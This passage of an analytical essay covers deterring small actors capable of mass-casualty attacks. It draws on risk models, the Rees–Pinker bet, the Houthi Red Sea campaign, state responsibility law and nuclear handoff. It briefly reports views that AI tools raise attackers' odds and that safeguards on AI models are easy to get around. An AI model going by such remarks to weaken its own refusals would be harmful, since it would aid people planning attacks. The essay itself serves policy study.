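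The formula also treats each person's decision as independent of everyone else's. Amodei notes that murderers copy one another, and that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s while mass shootings spread later, without any new technology to explain the change. If the same average of three attacks a year came in waves of ten, a new wave would begin only about every three years, and in roughly three years out of four none would begin. A long quiet period would then be poor evidence of safety. Copying could also raise the average, if one widely reported attack gave the idea to people who would not otherwise have thought of it.

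Dependence can also lower the risk. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, point out that harm on this scale is currently much harder for one person to do than for a group, and that a group's members generally have to share the aim. If 30,000 people could work only in teams of ten, they could form at most 3,000 separate teams at a time. Even if each team were as likely to attack as one person, the rate would drop to one attack in about 3,300 years. The true rate would probably be lower still, since all ten members would have to agree to attack and none could be willing to inform the police.

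Most attempts may also fail. A group with an even chance of meeting each of the six requirements for an attack succeeds once in 64 tries, so three attempts a year would mean about one success every 21 years. If better tools raised the chance of meeting each requirement to 80 per cent, three attempts a year would produce roughly four successes every five years. AI could therefore increase the danger both by adding people who try and by making each attempt more likely to work. But if N includes only fully competent people, it already accounts for some of the failures, and subtracting them again would count them twice.

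Neither number is known. Two experts whom Olvera consulted tried to estimate how many Americans have the means to misuse the published genomes of viruses. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, began with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students and reached 6,000 to 10,000, or up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, who works on biosecurity at the Archimedes Network, started with a larger group and ended with 40 to 70 people. Their estimates of N differ by a factor of several hundred, chiefly because they disagree about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody using the equipment night after night.

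The historical record doesn't settle p either. According to Olvera, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. No small actor has killed thousands with a disease. But if such attacks came at a steady average rate of one every 13 years, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 40 years, so the record makes only higher rates implausible. Without contradicting the record, p could have been as high as about 1 in 400,000 if 30,000 people had been capable throughout, or about 1 in 670 if only 50 had been. It could also be different for trained biologists than for others who might gain the same ability.

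### Sotos and the lifetime of civilisations

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used this kind of model to ask why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He supposed that advanced societies everywhere develop biotechnology to cure disease, and that it eventually gives many individuals the means to end their society. In his model, everyone with those means acts independently and has the same constant yearly probability of using them, whether through malice, accident or incompetence. The first use ends civilisation.

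The median survival time is then roughly 0.7 divided by Np. Sotos put N at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia with their nuclear arsenals. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he counted the people who had published scientific articles indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more publications. If a few new inventions gave 10,000 people the power to end civilisation, and each had a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of using it, the median survival time would be 700 years, with a 1 per cent risk of collapse in the first ten. If all 180,000 of the regular authors had that power, the median would fall to about 39 years at the same p. If the number of capable people grew by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

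Sotos also imagined about a million hospital staff who routinely engineer viruses to treat patients. To keep the risk of collapse at 1 per cent over ten years, each person's chance of setting off a catastrophe could be no more than 1 in a billion per year, and he doubted that human nature would allow a chance that low. After 80 times the median lifespan, only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain. The visible universe has about 10^24 stars, so even if every star had started with a civilisation, about one would be left.

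These results rest on assumptions, with very little evidence behind them. If N and p always stay above zero and the first attempt always works, every civilisation ends, and the values of N and p affect only how long that takes. Counting authors also overestimates how many people have the ability. Sotos's definition of N requires a person to be able to make the weapon and deliver it on a civilisation-ending scale, and he accepted that far fewer than 180,000 people were then engineering organisms. He considered defences, but argued that each new kind of attack would need a new remedy, which doctors would have to develop and distribute before the disease took hold. This is a reason to expect long periods of danger, but not to assume that the danger stays constant.

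Sotos was wrong to describe his survival times as a best case. He argued that any spread of values around the average p would shorten them. This is true when people differ from one another, since one person who is certain to attack is enough, but not when the average itself is uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody would ever attack and an even chance that p is twice the best guess. Civilisation then has a 62.5 per cent chance of lasting to the date at which Sotos's formula gives 50 per cent. Deep uncertainty about human motives therefore makes the long-run forecast somewhat less bleak, though p could still turn out to be higher than the best guess.

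### People who have wanted to kill without limit

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) asked who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. Someone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. That excludes most states and political terrorists. Al-Qaeda wants to change the world rather than kill everyone in it, and even suicide bombers usually die for a group they want to survive.

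Torres finds people with private grievances especially worrying, because there may be more of them than of any other type. Torres's main example is the pair of teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. Their propane bombs failed to explode, but could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks they would have pressed a button that killed everyone on Earth. They certainly wanted to kill and were ready to die, but their hatred was local, and nobody can know whether they would have wanted to kill all of humanity. In 2004, a welder named Marvin Heemeyer drove an armoured bulldozer through a Colorado town after a zoning dispute, wrecking buildings, but nobody died except Heemeyer himself. Torres treats him as a model for someone who might want to destroy civilisation without wanting to kill anybody.

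Human extinction is the most extreme aim an attacker might have. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes it from killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation and starting an apocalyptic war. Anyone estimating p has to decide which of these aims to count. An attack that killed a million people would transform international politics even if the attacker did not want everyone dead.

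Some groups have wanted to wipe out humanity, and Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three kinds of belief that might lead to that aim. Some cults and extreme religious movements think that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Aum's leader, for instance, wanted to start a final war and emerge from it as a new Christ. Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* published an appeal for research on a virus that would kill only humans, and a group called RISE planned to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The third belief is an extreme version of the moral view that reducing suffering matters above all else, which might imply that ending all human life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman found no violent group that had openly adopted it.

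Aum's leader and RISE both expected some people to survive, so neither would meet Torres's test for wanting extinction. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of extinction, but not about attacks that would kill millions. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the likelihood that terrorists will destroy humanity or civilisation "extremely low" in the near to medium term, mainly because such groups' ambitions have far exceeded their capabilities. The historical record is therefore hard to interpret. New tools will change little if catastrophic attacks have been rare because hardly anyone wants them, but the past is a poor guide if people wanted to carry them out and failed.

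The psychologist Steven Pinker offered a way to separate the two explanations. He argued that if many people were eager for senseless destruction, every city would have bombings, shootings and sabotage daily, because such attacks are already easy. How seldom they happen is better evidence about the newcomers than anything known about virologists, since almost anyone can start a fire or drive a car into a crowd. It shows that the wish to kill strangers in large numbers is rare, though some people act on it every year.

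Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, disputes this kind of reassurance. He said in an interview that as biotechnology spreads, the pool that might contain one person with such motives grows "thousands or millions of times larger". *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), opens with this remark and disputes Ord's view of biological risk. It is part of a long series arguing that such estimates go beyond the evidence given for them. Thorstad is right to ask for more evidence, because Ord's remark concerns N, and a larger pool is dangerous only in proportion to how many of its members could do the work and would want to. But the lack of evidence he points out does not show that p is small enough to cancel a growth in N of a thousandfold or more.

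The number of people with such motives may also change. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković warns against treating this group as fixed. He proposes that totalitarian rule creates a significant share of them, either by teaching contempt for life or by brutalising its victims. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The suggestion is plausible, though a novel is not evidence of how often this happens. If he is right, a harsh enough effort to prevent attacks could increase the number of people who want to carry one out.

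### The Rees–Pinker bet

People could also cause a catastrophe by accident, and in *Agential Risks*, Torres thought that far more people might do so by accident than on purpose. The best-known wager on the subject covered both. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet Pinker $400 that a single instance of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. "Casualties" was meant to include people who needed hospital treatment, not only those who died. Rees thought that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. Pinker relied on the small number of people with a motive and on the fact that nothing of the kind had ever happened.

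Covid-19 then passed a million casualties well within the time allowed. Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker if it had spread naturally from animals. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) recalled that neither man had expected the cause to be so unclear, so they had never written down strict rules for deciding the bet. They eventually used a question from the forecasting site Metaculus. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, complained that most of the agencies would never take a position. The question closed with the answer "no" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won.

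Shortly before that, Pinker had told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 per cent. A leak would have meant that he had lost the bet, which was about to be settled in his favour. The origin of COVID is still disputed. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal source. Its members' account in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* also mentions requests for information that were still outstanding. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin.

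Even a confirmed leak would have been an accident, so it would not show how many people want to cause a plague. A clear result would not have settled much about the underlying risk either. Suppose, for illustration, that Rees had put the chance of a disaster at 50 per cent and Pinker at 5 per cent. A period without a disaster would have favoured Pinker's estimate by less than two to one, while an undisputed disaster would have favoured Rees's by ten to one.

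## Deterring groups and individuals

Whether a capable person attacks depends partly on what they expect to happen afterwards, and a government can influence that. A threat of punishment should deter an attacker if

q × C > s × B

Here q is the chance that the government identifies and punishes the attacker, and C is how bad the punishment would be for them. s is the chance that the attack succeeds and B is what success is worth to the attacker, so s × B is the expected gain. A blackmailer who sees an even chance of extracting $100,000 has an expected gain of $50,000. If prison would be as bad for them as losing $500,000, the threat of prison deters them as long as they think the chance of arrest and conviction is above 10 per cent. All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a government that can trace attackers has to make sure they know it can.

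The threat of punishment fails against a suicidal attacker because the police cannot punish a dead person, even if they identify the body within hours. Against an anonymous attacker, the threat is weak because punishment is unlikely. If only one attack in a thousand leads to a conviction, the punishment must outweigh the expected gain a thousandfold to deter the attacker, and few punishments are that severe.

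C includes only the extra harm that attackers expect to suffer because they attacked. It is therefore close to zero for attackers who expect to be just as badly off if they refrain, even though they may well survive and go to prison. In March 1995 the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo expected a police raid whether or not they attacked, so the prospect of one gave them little reason to hold back. A threat therefore has to come with a believable promise to leave the other side alone if it refrains.

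### The case that terrorists can be deterred

After September 2001, many strategists gave up on deterring terrorists. President Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy held that traditional deterrence would not work against them. The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva disagreed in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005). They answered the objections that terrorists are irrational, care too much about their cause to fear punishment, and have no "return address" for retaliation.

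On rationality, they answer that deterrence needs only a group whose decisions respond to what it stands to gain or lose. Individual members may be fanatics, but groups usually choose tactics that serve their goals, and have often found it useful to cooperate with people whose beliefs they despise.

The objection about motivation is harder to answer. Trager and Zagorcheva replied that people who would give their lives for a cause still fear for the cause, so a government can threaten the cause. This works only if both sides prefer some outcome to an all-out fight, which Trager and Zagorcheva thought was usually the case. The vast majority of the 42 foreign groups then on the American terrorist list cared at least somewhat more about a conflict at home than about the United States. The United States could offer to stay out of that conflict, and threaten to turn it against any group that helped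 al-Qaeda.

Knowing where to find a group's members matters less if a government targets the group's cause instead. The government can, without finding any of its members, arm the group's local enemies, block its fundraising or press others to make no concessions to it.

Their main example was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its political aims and made further concessions conditional on it staying away from al-Qaeda. The movement signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leaders later ran an autonomous region. This fits the theory, though the leaders may have wanted that outcome anyway.

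Trager and Zagorcheva also cite a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah agreed to stop attacking targets inside Israel and Israel agreed to spare Lebanese civilians. They wrote that it had generally limited the conflict since then. In July 2006, a few months after their article came out, a Hezbollah raid across the border set off a month of war. Ten years of partial restraint is still worth having, but a state could not rely on such an agreement if one failure might kill a million people.

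They also recommended making threats early in a plot. Suppose a group values success at 100 units and would lose 50 if punished. Once the bomb is ready and has an 80 per cent chance of working, the expected gain is 80, and even certain punishment would not deter the group. At the start, when the plan has a 5 per cent chance of working, the expected gain is 5, and a 10 per cent risk of punishment would offset that. The argument depends on plots looking unpromising at first. An AI model that raised the early odds to 40 per cent would raise the necessary risk of punishment to 80 per cent.

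*Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, an article in the journal Homeland Security Affairs, accepts that terrorists can be deterred in principle but objects that the threats would have to be so brutal that Americans would not tolerate them. This is a fair criticism of threats against families or whole communities, which Trager and Zagorcheva also thought likely to win the terrorists more support. It is a weaker criticism of measures such as freezing money or aiding a rival.

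Trager and Zagorcheva conceded that deterrence cannot work on a highly motivated group that wants the exact opposite of what the state wants. They placed only parts of the al-Qaeda network in this category. The few groups that have wanted to wipe out humanity also belong there, since no government could offer them anything they would prefer to that goal. Such a group may hold back under threat, but only while it prepares a larger attack.

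### Leaders, financiers, suppliers and lone attackers

The leaders of a large plot often send others to die and plan to live to see the result, so they have more to lose than their recruits. But it is hard to make them believe a threat. Between 1983 and 1998, the United States responded with military force to only three of some 2,400 terrorist incidents directed against it. Osama bin Laden may have concluded from this, and from the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia, that the United States would not fight back.

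Financiers are probably the easiest to deter. A donor usually has a business, a family and a reputation to lose, and may care less about the cause than the fighters do. Money is hard to trace before an attack, but investigators can concentrate on it afterwards. In November 2002 American officials announced that they had traced tens of millions of dollars flowing to al-Qaeda, mostly from Saudi sources. Even if investigators trace the money too late to stop one attack, they warn anyone who might fund another.

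Like financiers, suppliers who sell for profit can be deterred, because a fine or the loss of a licence can easily exceed what they earn from one sale. But a threat cannot deter a supplier who does not know what the goods are for. The law can penalize this ignorance by requiring sellers to check their customers, but this helps only with goods that have few innocent buyers.

A lone attacker has no donors or accomplices for the government to threaten, and often no political movement, which leaves the ordinary threat of prison. That threat probably stops many people, just as it stops many would-be burglars even though some burglars are never caught. The few who go ahead either expect to escape, as the Unabomber did, or do not care if they are caught, and harsher sentences would do little to deter either group.

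New technology makes deterrence harder by replacing the helpers an attacker once needed. When a plot required a banker, a chemist and a driver, a government could try to deter any of them as well as the attacker. If a tool does their work, the government has only the attacker left to deter, who is usually the hardest to dissuade. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's 2026 cases, for example, had no team.

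### The Houthi campaign against Red Sea shipping

The Houthis, who govern much of northern Yemen with Iranian support, are a good test of punishment because they usually announce their attacks. This puts q close to one, so any failure of deterrence must come from the other terms. The Houthis are also much larger than a typical small actor. *A Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, estimates that they have about 350,000 fighters.

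In November 2023 the Houthis began attacking merchant ships, saying they were acting against Israel on behalf of Gaza. By June 2025 they had targeted at least 176 ships, although only 17 per cent had publicly known links to Israel, the United States or Britain. Traffic held steady for the first month. Then, on 18 December, a committee that advises the London insurance market widened the area it considered high-risk. Transits dropped suddenly, war-risk premiums rose tenfold over the following weeks, and ships went around Africa instead. After that, the number of attacks hardly affected traffic. It did not recover even when the attacks stopped, partly because premiums take two or three months of calm to return to normal.

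The Houthis could therefore impose large costs with few successful strikes, while the navies protecting the ships had to respond to every attack. If a warship fires a $2 million missile at a $20,000 drone, to use roughly realistic prices, the defender spends a hundred times as much as the attacker. The missile is still worth its price if it saves a $100 million ship. The more serious problem is that the defender may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

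From January 2024 the United States and Britain also bombed Yemen. Many of the early strikes hit mobile launchers just before they fired, which protected ships but did not discourage further launches. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a much heavier campaign. ACLED recorded 461 airstrike events in 51 days, 47 per cent more than in the whole previous campaign, and about 515 deaths, compared with 35. At least 30 of the strikes targeted Houthi leaders but reportedly killed only mid-ranking officers. According to Gulf News' *Red Sea erupts again*, American officials put the cost at more than $1 billion, which is about $20 million a day.

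On 6 May 2025 Oman announced a truce under which the United States and the Houthis would not target each other. Trump said the Houthis had "capitulated", while they celebrated an American surrender. The attacks on American ships stopped. But the campaign did not end the attacks on merchant ships, which had stopped by December 2024, three months before it began, and it did not prevent them from resuming. In July 2025 the Houthis sank two merchant ships within days of each other and killed some of the crew, as AP's *What to know as Yemen's Houthi rebels launch new, more violent attacks* (2025) reported. The attacks stopped again that October, after a peace plan for Gaza took effect.

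Financial pressure seems to have influenced the Houthis at least as much as bombing. In May 2024 Yemen's internationally recognised government tried to take control of the banks in Houthi territory. The Houthis attacked merchant ships more often in the last week of that month than in any earlier week, and attacks set monthly records in June and July. Saudi Arabia brokered a deal that lifted the restrictions in July, and the attacks then paused for two weeks. This supports Trager and Zagorcheva's view that a group's political aims give others leverage over it. Using that leverage also carries a risk, because the Houthis had learned that attacking ships could win concessions.

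Saudi Arabia lost much of its leverage over the Houthis in early 2025, when the United States designated them a foreign terrorist organisation. Under a peace plan brokered by the United Nations, Saudi Arabia was going to pay public salaries in Houthi areas, where state employees had gone without regular pay since 2016. The designation made those payments legally impossible. Arab Center Washington DC's *Saudi Arabia's Yemen Dilemma* (2026) argues that the resulting shortage of money helped end a truce between the Houthis and Saudi Arabia that had lasted since 2022. Once the money was no longer on offer, the Houthis had less to lose by breaking the truce.

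The break came on 13 July 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, when bombs hit the runway at Sanaa as a plane arrived from Tehran. Yemen's recognised government claimed responsibility, but the Houthis blamed Saudi Arabia, struck a Saudi airport, declared a blockade of Saudi shipping and attacked two tankers. Tracking data showed that only eleven commodity vessels passed through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea on 26 July, the fewest in months (Tan, 2026, *Red Sea shipping slows after Houthi attack on Saudi Arabia, data shows*). Iran had reportedly asked the Houthis to prepare for such attacks, so lost salaries are only part of the explanation.

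Saudi retaliation has not restored the truce. The kingdom bombed Houthi military sites on 24 July, calling the strikes a proportionate response, and about a day later missiles and drones set fire to a Saudi refinery. In November, Al-Monitor's *Houthis say hit two Saudi ports in response to coalition strikes* (2026) reported an attack on the tallest tower in Riyadh's financial district that wounded 11 people. At the end of the month, the Saudi-led coalition struck the main fuel port in Houthi territory. The Houthis said they attacked Jeddah's port and two gas facilities in response, but MarineLink's *Houthis Claim Attacks on Saudi Arabia's Jeddah Port, Gas Facilities* (2026) reported that Saudi authorities had not confirmed those attacks.

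Meanwhile the truce between the Houthis and the United States held. In September the Houthis pledged not to target American ships after Trump cancelled planned strikes, according to Euronews' *Houthis pledge not to target US ships after Trump scraps Yemen strikes* (2026). Saudi Arabia asked Washington for help but received little besides intelligence, according to the Lowy Institute's *An America-First approach in Yemen* (2026).

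Punishment has therefore influenced whom the Houthis attack more than whether they attack. The threat of American bombing probably helps to protect American ships, but so does the American offer to stay out of the war, and the evidence cannot separate the two effects. The Houthis also deter the United States. CSIS's *The Houthis Enter the Iran War and Everything Gets Worse* (2026) judged in August that Trump almost certainly did not want another front, particularly one that could raise oil prices before the midterm elections. Raw Story's *Hasty Trump move during swirling scandal blows up into strategic failure* (2026) reported that some officials think the truce gave the Houthis time to rebuild. Trager and Zagorcheva saw this danger in groups that go quiet under threat.

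The record on denial is mixed for a different reason. Israel intercepted most of what the Houthis fired at it, and flights at its main airport began to recover in December 2024 despite almost daily attacks. But on 4 May 2025 one missile got through and injured four people, and several airlines suspended all flights to Israel. Shipping companies and insurers reacted similarly to the danger in the Red Sea. A defence has to fail so rarely that private companies trust it enough to keep trading, so an attacker who aims to frighten them may need only a few successes.

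### Why denial has to work better against a disease

An attacker who expects to stay anonymous weighs only the expected gain against the effort. Denial can still deter this attacker by lowering the chance of success or by making each attempt more work. Unlike punishment, it can also protect people from an attacker who cannot be deterred.

Trager and Zagorcheva argued that defences are useful even when they push attackers elsewhere, because terrorists who must settle for less valuable targets gain less and so have less reason to attack at all. They were replying to critics who thought guarding buildings was futile. The critics pointed to the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which terrorists bombed in 1998 partly because they were less well guarded than buildings in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva's argument applies less to someone who wants to kill strangers and does not care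 which ones.

How reliable a defence must be depends on how much damage one failure can do. If a city stops 90 of 100 attack drones, the ten that get through do about a tenth of the damage that all 100 would have done. If ten groups each try to release a contagious disease, and the authorities have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. One release may be enough to cause an epidemic. To reduce the chance of any release to 1 per cent, the authorities would need a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attempt.

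Defences against a pathogen can also work after its release, although they too have to pass a threshold. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Halving the number of people each person infects reduces that to about 58, which gives doctors time, but the epidemic keeps growing. It shrinks only if the defences prevent more than two thirds of infections. A drone defence has no such threshold, because a drone that gets through does not produce more drones.

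### Deterring states and denying rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based their policy for advanced AI on the difference between opponents who respond to threats and opponents who may not. They proposed that the great powers deter one another from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. A state that tried could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

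The paper recommends denial for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It argues that threats can restrain what a great power intends to do, but rogue actors are less predictable, so states should limit what these actors can do. States already keep enriched uranium away from terrorists, and the paper would have them treat advanced AI chips the same way, protect the files of powerful models from theft, and make public models refuse dangerous requests. Denial and deterrence between states depend on each other, because deterrence becomes less stable if a group that ignores threats can acquire a large stock of chips.

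Denial and punishment overlap. Denying chips to terrorists means threatening to punish smugglers, who have businesses to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed fines, criminal charges and bans on further purchases for anyone caught with unauthorized chips. The Houthis do not fit neatly into either category. Threats and offers affect them because they have territory, revenue and a truce to protect, but they have also used Iranian missile technology despite a United Nations arms embargo.

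Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, were more pessimistic about denial. Writing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, they considered how AI might undermine US defences. They agreed that deterrence could fail when nobody can tell who attacked. A disease that is slow to cause symptoms might be almost impossible to trace, and AI could also produce false evidence against someone else.

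But they doubted that states could keep the technology away from small groups. They wrote that safeguards on AI models are easy to get around, that open models are not far behind the best commercial ones, and that the United States cannot control what other countries release. They admitted they had found no satisfactory answer. One option they described was a modern form of civil defence, with countermeasures spread around the country and ready for rapid use, though they noted that governments have always been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never arrive.

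Some of this disagreement comes from a difference in focus. Hendrycks and colleagues concentrated on chips, which are physical objects that a few companies make and inspectors can count. Generous and colleagues focused on the knowledge that a model provides, which anyone can copy once the model is public. Chip controls could stop a terrorist group from training a leading model or running thousands of AI agents at once, but they would do little to stop a single person with a downloaded model and a good home computer. If threats do not deter that person either, a government has to control the other things an attack requires, or rely on defences that still work once the attack has begun.

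## When a private attack becomes a conflict between states

A government that cannot deter a private attacker may be able to deter the government of the country where the attacker lives, which has a capital, an army and revenue to lose. If the victim can hold that government responsible for attacks, the likely punishment outweighs anything it would gain by allowing them. The host government then has a reason to police the group itself, with informers, courts and border guards that no foreign power has there.

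How well threatening another government works depends on what that government did. It may have ordered the attack. It may have sponsored the group with money, weapons or training but let it choose its own targets. It may have tolerated a group it could have expelled, as the Taliban tolerated al-Qaeda. Or it may have been unable to stop a plot it knew nothing about. Three of the four pilots of 11 September 2001 had lived in Hamburg, and all four had trained in the United States, but neither the German nor the American government stopped them. A threat can persuade a government to withdraw an order, cut off money or close a camp. Germany had no such decision to reverse, so a threat could at most have pushed it to police better, and an offer of help would probably have done that more easily.

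### What a state has to answer for

Even when investigators know who carried out an attack and who helped, lawyers still have to decide whether it counts as an act of a state. The main statement of the rules is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A state is responsible for what its soldiers and officials do, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for what private people do only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their actions as its own.

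Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for what the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, but not for everything the contras did, because their general dependence on American help was not enough. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" as enough, which means helping to plan and supervise a group's operations as well as paying for them. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was judging individuals rather than states, and left the degree of control to be decided case by case. A state that only funds a group may therefore be responsible for the funding but not for the group's attacks.

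A state can also be at fault for what it allows. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never found out who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The precedent helps victims when the attacker is unknown, because they have to prove only what the host government knew.

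Seventeen days after the September 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council turned this general duty into detailed obligations for every state. Its *Resolution 1373 (2001)* bans active or passive support for terrorists. States must deny them safe haven, freeze their money, stop them from using national territory against other countries and give other governments early warning. The resolution does not define terrorism. It created a committee to monitor compliance but set no penalty for states that fall short.

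The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* bars states from helping any "non-State actor", meaning anyone acting without a state's lawful authority, to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the relevant materials and outlaw attempts by such actors to get these weapons. The resolution has gaps in the areas where small actors have gained most, because it does not deal with malicious software and covers only delivery systems "specially designed" for such weapons, which excludes ordinary commercial drones.

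### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

The resolutions do not settle whether a victim may use force inside a country whose government did not carry out the attack. The UN Charter bans force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state acting in self-defence may strike a group in another country without that country's consent if the government there will not or cannot suppress the group.

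Israel used this argument to justify its raids into Lebanon in the 1970s, but the Security Council condemned the raids. The United States took it up in the 1990s and stated it formally in 2014, when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria. The doctrine has reasonable arguments behind it. The Charter's article on self-defence does not require the attacker to be a state, and no government will put up with attacks across a border just because its neighbour is weak. Some lawyers also see the doctrine as an additional restraint, since the victim must first ask whether the host government could deal with the group.

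Brunnée and Toope (2017), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, objected that so broad an exception would contradict the ban on force it is supposed to qualify. The state that wants to strike decides for itself whether its neighbour is unwilling or unable, and other states have no agreed standard for checking that decision. A government doing its best against a group it cannot defeat faces foreign military operations whether or not it consents. An article in Just Security raises the further problem of whether that government keeps its own right of self-defence. Both sides could be fighting lawfully unless it loses that right, and the loss would need to be explained.

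A 2016 survey counted ten states that explicitly endorsed the "unwilling or unable" doctrine and three that implicitly did. Brunnée and Toope accepted only five and thought the British position ambiguous. They contrasted these states with the Non-Aligned Movement, whose 120 members had called for a restrictive reading of self-defence. Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, gave the doctrine its best-known formulation but observed that almost nobody had discussed what the test requires. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (2015) criticised other scholars for citing Deeks as proof of state practice, although Deeks had found no clear case of states following the test out of a sense of legal obligation. The evidence that the doctrine is already law is therefore thin. RSIL's *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Doctrine and the View from Pakistan*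 reaches the same conclusion, though Pakistan has an obvious interest in the answer.

More capable small actors would make the "unable" part of the "unwilling or unable" test even harder to apply. A competent government can find a camp with a thousand fighters, but it can't be sure of finding one person with a laptop or a small laboratory, so every country would sometimes count as unable. In practice only weak countries would risk being bombed for it. Nobody proposed bombing Hamburg after the September 11 attacks, although several of the plotters had lived there. "Unwilling" could also come to include governments that refuse to monitor their citizens closely, if other states accept Bostrom's claim that such a refusal endangers everyone else.

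Germany and Belgium proposed a narrower rule for Syria. They argued that force was justified there because Islamic State had taken territory out of the government's control, as the Security Council had confirmed. This rule would be much harder to abuse, but it wouldn't justify force against a hidden cell that holds no territory.

### Why states would not give terrorists a nuclear weapon

Holding governments responsible for attacks by private groups looks most promising for nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, asked whether a state might secretly give a bomb to terrorists. A leader who did not fear retaliation could use the bomb directly, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only for a leader who expects to stay anonymous.

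No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so the political scientists Lieber and Press looked at how often investigators identify the group behind a conventional attack. Their data covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff"* (2013) reports that investigators traced 40 per cent of the attacks that killed fewer than five people and 73 per cent of those that killed more than 100. They traced 36 of the 37 attacks, or 97 per cent, that killed at least ten people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press attributed the pattern to governments searching much harder after a massacre.

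Lieber and Press inferred a terrorist group's sponsor from what was known about the group. A leader would trust only a group with a long record of cooperation, and most groups have just one or two sponsors. Of the states that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that investigators usually succeed through phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies, so the case does not depend on matching a bomb's debris to a reactor. When a reader suggested that the sponsor could blame a rogue officer, Press replied that no leader would risk the country on the chance that an enraged enemy would believe that.

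The 97 per cent comes from a small sample, which a true rate of about 86 per cent could also have produced. But the argument does not need such a high rate, because a 73 per cent chance of losing power and probably their lives would stop most leaders. A bigger problem is that the percentages describe groups, many of which want the credit, whereas a state that wanted secrecy would tell its agents to stay silent.

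Other critics thought the two had focused on the wrong danger. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, noted that they assume the material comes from a state, when it might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considered theft more likely than a handover, given a world stock of about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A threat of retaliation can still help prevent theft by giving governments a reason to guard what they have.

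### Weapons with no national source

The list of suspects after a nuclear attack is short because few states can make nuclear material. Many governments and private groups can write malicious software, and anyone who steals or downloads it can use it. A pathogen may reveal more about its origin, but that evidence can be misleading. After the anthrax letters of 2001, genetic analysis led investigators to a US Army laboratory. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, who worked there and died before prosecutors could bring charges. Because the anthrax had come from the US government, there was no foreign state to hold responsible.

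A large death toll would still bring a huge investigation. But if the cause were a disease, investigators would start late and might be unable to tell whether there had been an attack. The origin of Covid-19, for example, remains in dispute.

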